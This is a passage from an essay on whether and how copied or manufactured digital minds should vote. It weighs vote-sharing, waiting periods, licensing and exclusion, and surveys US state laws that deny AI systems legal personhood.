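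Vote-sharing is fairest at the moment of copying, when the copies have the same memories and opinions, and becomes less fair as their lives diverge. After 30 years, a hundred copies may have different jobs, friends and politics, and the law binds each of them as fully as it binds anyone else, but each still has only a hundredth of a vote. A participant in Armstrong's discussion raised a similar worry about a proposal to transfer a person's rights to any illegal copies. With a hundred copies, a hundredth of the property and the guaranteed income might be too little for each to live on.

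The proposal in Armstrong's discussion covered copies made "electronic or flesh", which would include children. If two parents divided their two votes equally with their children, each member of a one-child family would have two thirds of a vote, and each member of a four-child family would have one third. Most people would think it unjust to give someone a smaller vote because they had more siblings. Vote-sharing is easier to defend for a new copy because, unlike a child, it begins with the original's views.

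Some minds have no original to share a vote with. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imagined emulation that a company builds by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The paper lists wrongful disenfranchisement among the ways people might mistreat such a mind. If Emma gets no vote because of how her makers created her, she has to obey laws she has no say in. But giving her a full vote would let a company avoid the sharing rule by manufacturing 21 new minds instead of copying an existing one.

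If 2,000 volunteers each gave up a two-thousandth of a vote, Emma could have a full vote without increasing the total number of votes. But a second Emma would need another full vote from donors, and volunteers who agreed to a brain scan may not have agreed to give up political power. A mind trained on the writings of millions of people would have no clear group of donors. Companies could also blend or alter copies until they qualified as new minds, so someone would have to decide how different a copy must be to qualify.

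### Waiting for copies to diverge

Another participant suggested giving new copies a vote after a moderate period, once they had become different from the original. Parents already face a similar delay, since they can pass their values on to their children but the children can't vote for 18 years. A delay would stop someone from gaining votes by making copies the day before an election and merging them again the day after.

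A waiting period before new minds can vote is hard to set when minds run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18 years in less than a week, so a wait measured in its own experience would hardly delay an attack. If the wait were 18 calendar years, the same mind would experience it as 18,000 years. The attacker could also store the copies switched off and start them on polling day, unless the rule required them to have been running during the wait.

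Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a reason for requiring voters to have lived continuously for some time. They think a person exercises the two moral powers over time, and they doubt that a language-model instance lasting only a few minutes could be a person. This would justify refusing votes to copies that exist only for polling day, but not to copies that have lived for years and still agree with one another.

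Officials could test whether copies had diverged, but several of Armstrong's readers expected copiers to get around the test. If copies had to differ on 20 of 100 questions, their maker could vary their tastes in food and music without changing their politics. Officials could instead require political differences, but this would punish copies who had thought carefully and still agreed. One reader remarked that a government that dictates how copies must differ so that they vote differently might as well set the policy itself.

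A delay also only postpones B's win until the 21 copies qualify. The wait gives other people time to respond, but it wrongs copies who become independent early and have to live under laws they can't vote on.

### Licensing new minds

The other option in Bostrom and Shulman's dilemma is licensing, which controls how many minds come into existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital reproduction to a machine that could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect human societies would restrict its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits.

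A bond that protects the new minds from poverty may not protect elections. Suppose the maker must deposit £100,000 for each mind, and the state returns it once the mind can support itself. Making 21 copies requires £2.1 million, but if the maker gets the money back after a year, the cost is only the interest, about £105,000 at 5%, which a rich person might willingly pay to control a government.

A quota limits the numbers directly, but its effect depends on who gets the permits. If all 100 voters receive one, but only 15 of the 60 A-supporters use theirs while all 40 B-supporters do, B wins by 80 to 75. If people can sell their permits, a rich buyer can collect them. If officials choose among applicants, they can favour their own side, as critics accused the Clinton administration of doing with citizenship. A small quota at least makes the change gradual. With five permits a year, B-supporters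 would need every permit for more than four years to overtake A, which gives everyone else time to notice and object.

A licensing rule must also cover minds made without a licence. Giving them votes would reward breaking the law, but denying them votes would disenfranchise individuals for an offence somebody else committed. One of Armstrong's readers predicted that licensing would produce either a huge disenfranchised majority of copies or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppressed. Another proposed transferring the maker's rights to the illegal copy as a deterrent, but someone pointed out in reply that a mind about to be copied may have no reason to care more about the original than about the copy.

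Enforcement would be intrusive, because anyone with suitable hardware could make a mind in private. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers that could run minds. To protect owners' privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its other memories. But whoever controlled the inspectors could have them ignore illegal copies that supported the party they favored.

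### Excluding digital minds

If only biological humans can vote, nobody gains a vote by copying or manufacturing minds. But anyone who can turn voters into digital minds can remove them from the electorate. Suppose that of 100 biological voters, 60 support A and 40 support B, and a company offers dying people the chance to survive as software. If 21 of A's supporters and none of B's accept, B wins by 40 to 39. A government that favoured B could subsidise the procedure in districts that supported A.

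The people who accepted might reasonably object that they were still the same citizens. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can be a form of survival, much like waking from a coma. A philosopher who thinks that only biological brains can be conscious would disagree. That view wouldn't violate Bostrom and Shulman's principle against discriminating by substrate (what a mind is made of). *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the principle protects only minds with the same conscious experience.

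Exclusion also becomes harder to defend as the number of excluded minds grows. If a million humans made all the laws for a billion conscious digital workers, the humans would have the power and the incentive to exploit the workers. Bostrom and Shulman warn against creating an abused lower caste of machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests basic protections, such as the ability to refuse tasks and to ask to leave. These would help, but the minds would still depend on humans to keep the protections in place.

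Combining rules may work better than using any one alone. New copies could share a vote at first, and each year a lottery could give a full vote to a limited number of minds. The lottery would have to draw among families of copies rather than individual minds, because otherwise someone who entered 1,000 copies against 10 other candidates would win about 99% of the places. Officials would still have to decide which minds belonged to the same family, and independent minds might wait a long time for a full vote.

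### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have started to rule out legal status for AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, and four of those bills have become law.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
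| North Dakota | 2023 | Bars legal personhood for AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and various other entities |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the legal meaning of "person" |

Idaho's legislators passed the earliest law mainly in reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and it had little to do with digital minds. The statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, makes an exception for the corporations and municipalities that the state already recognised. Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's ban, told Bloomberg Law (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) that AI had expanded over the previous year in ways nobody could have anticipated.

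Missouri's *House Bill 1769* would treat AI systems as non-sentient for all legal purposes and would not recognise them as spouses. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would also declare that no AI system is conscious. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state was not among the four with a law on the subject in force that September.

None of the four enacted laws is specifically about voting. Tennessee's comes closest, since its sponsors mentioned AI chatbots on ballots. According to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), candidates in Wyoming and abroad had tried to run AI systems for public office, which concerns AI as a candidate rather than a voter. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 on the bill, whose companion became law in April 2026. In 2023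 Arizona's legislature passed a bill that would have kept AI out of election machines, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1565* summary, but the governor vetoed it.

A state can bar AI systems from voting without denying them legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons but can't vote, and a state could likewise let an AI system own property or answer for harm in court. AI Frontiers suggests banning only AI voting, as a better response to the risk that a single company could create a very large number of digital voters. Tennessee's ban on AI personhood may also cover more than its sponsors intended. If a human could survive as an emulation, the survivor would be a software program, and so apparently no longer a person under the state's law.

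The laws also have no expiry date. The Regulatory Review recommends requiring legislators to renew such bans after ten years, or to review them if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project is already challenging Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

There is a good argument for denying copied or manufactured minds the vote at first, because wrongly including them is harder to correct than wrongly excluding them. Legislators can later admit minds that they wrongly left out, but if they give equal votes to minds that anyone can copy, a manufactured majority could block every attempt to change the rule. A temporary ban on AI voting would be enough to prevent this, and it wouldn't require legislators to decide whether machines can be conscious. But the people deciding whether to renew the ban would all be human, and each of them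 would lose some power by letting it lapse.
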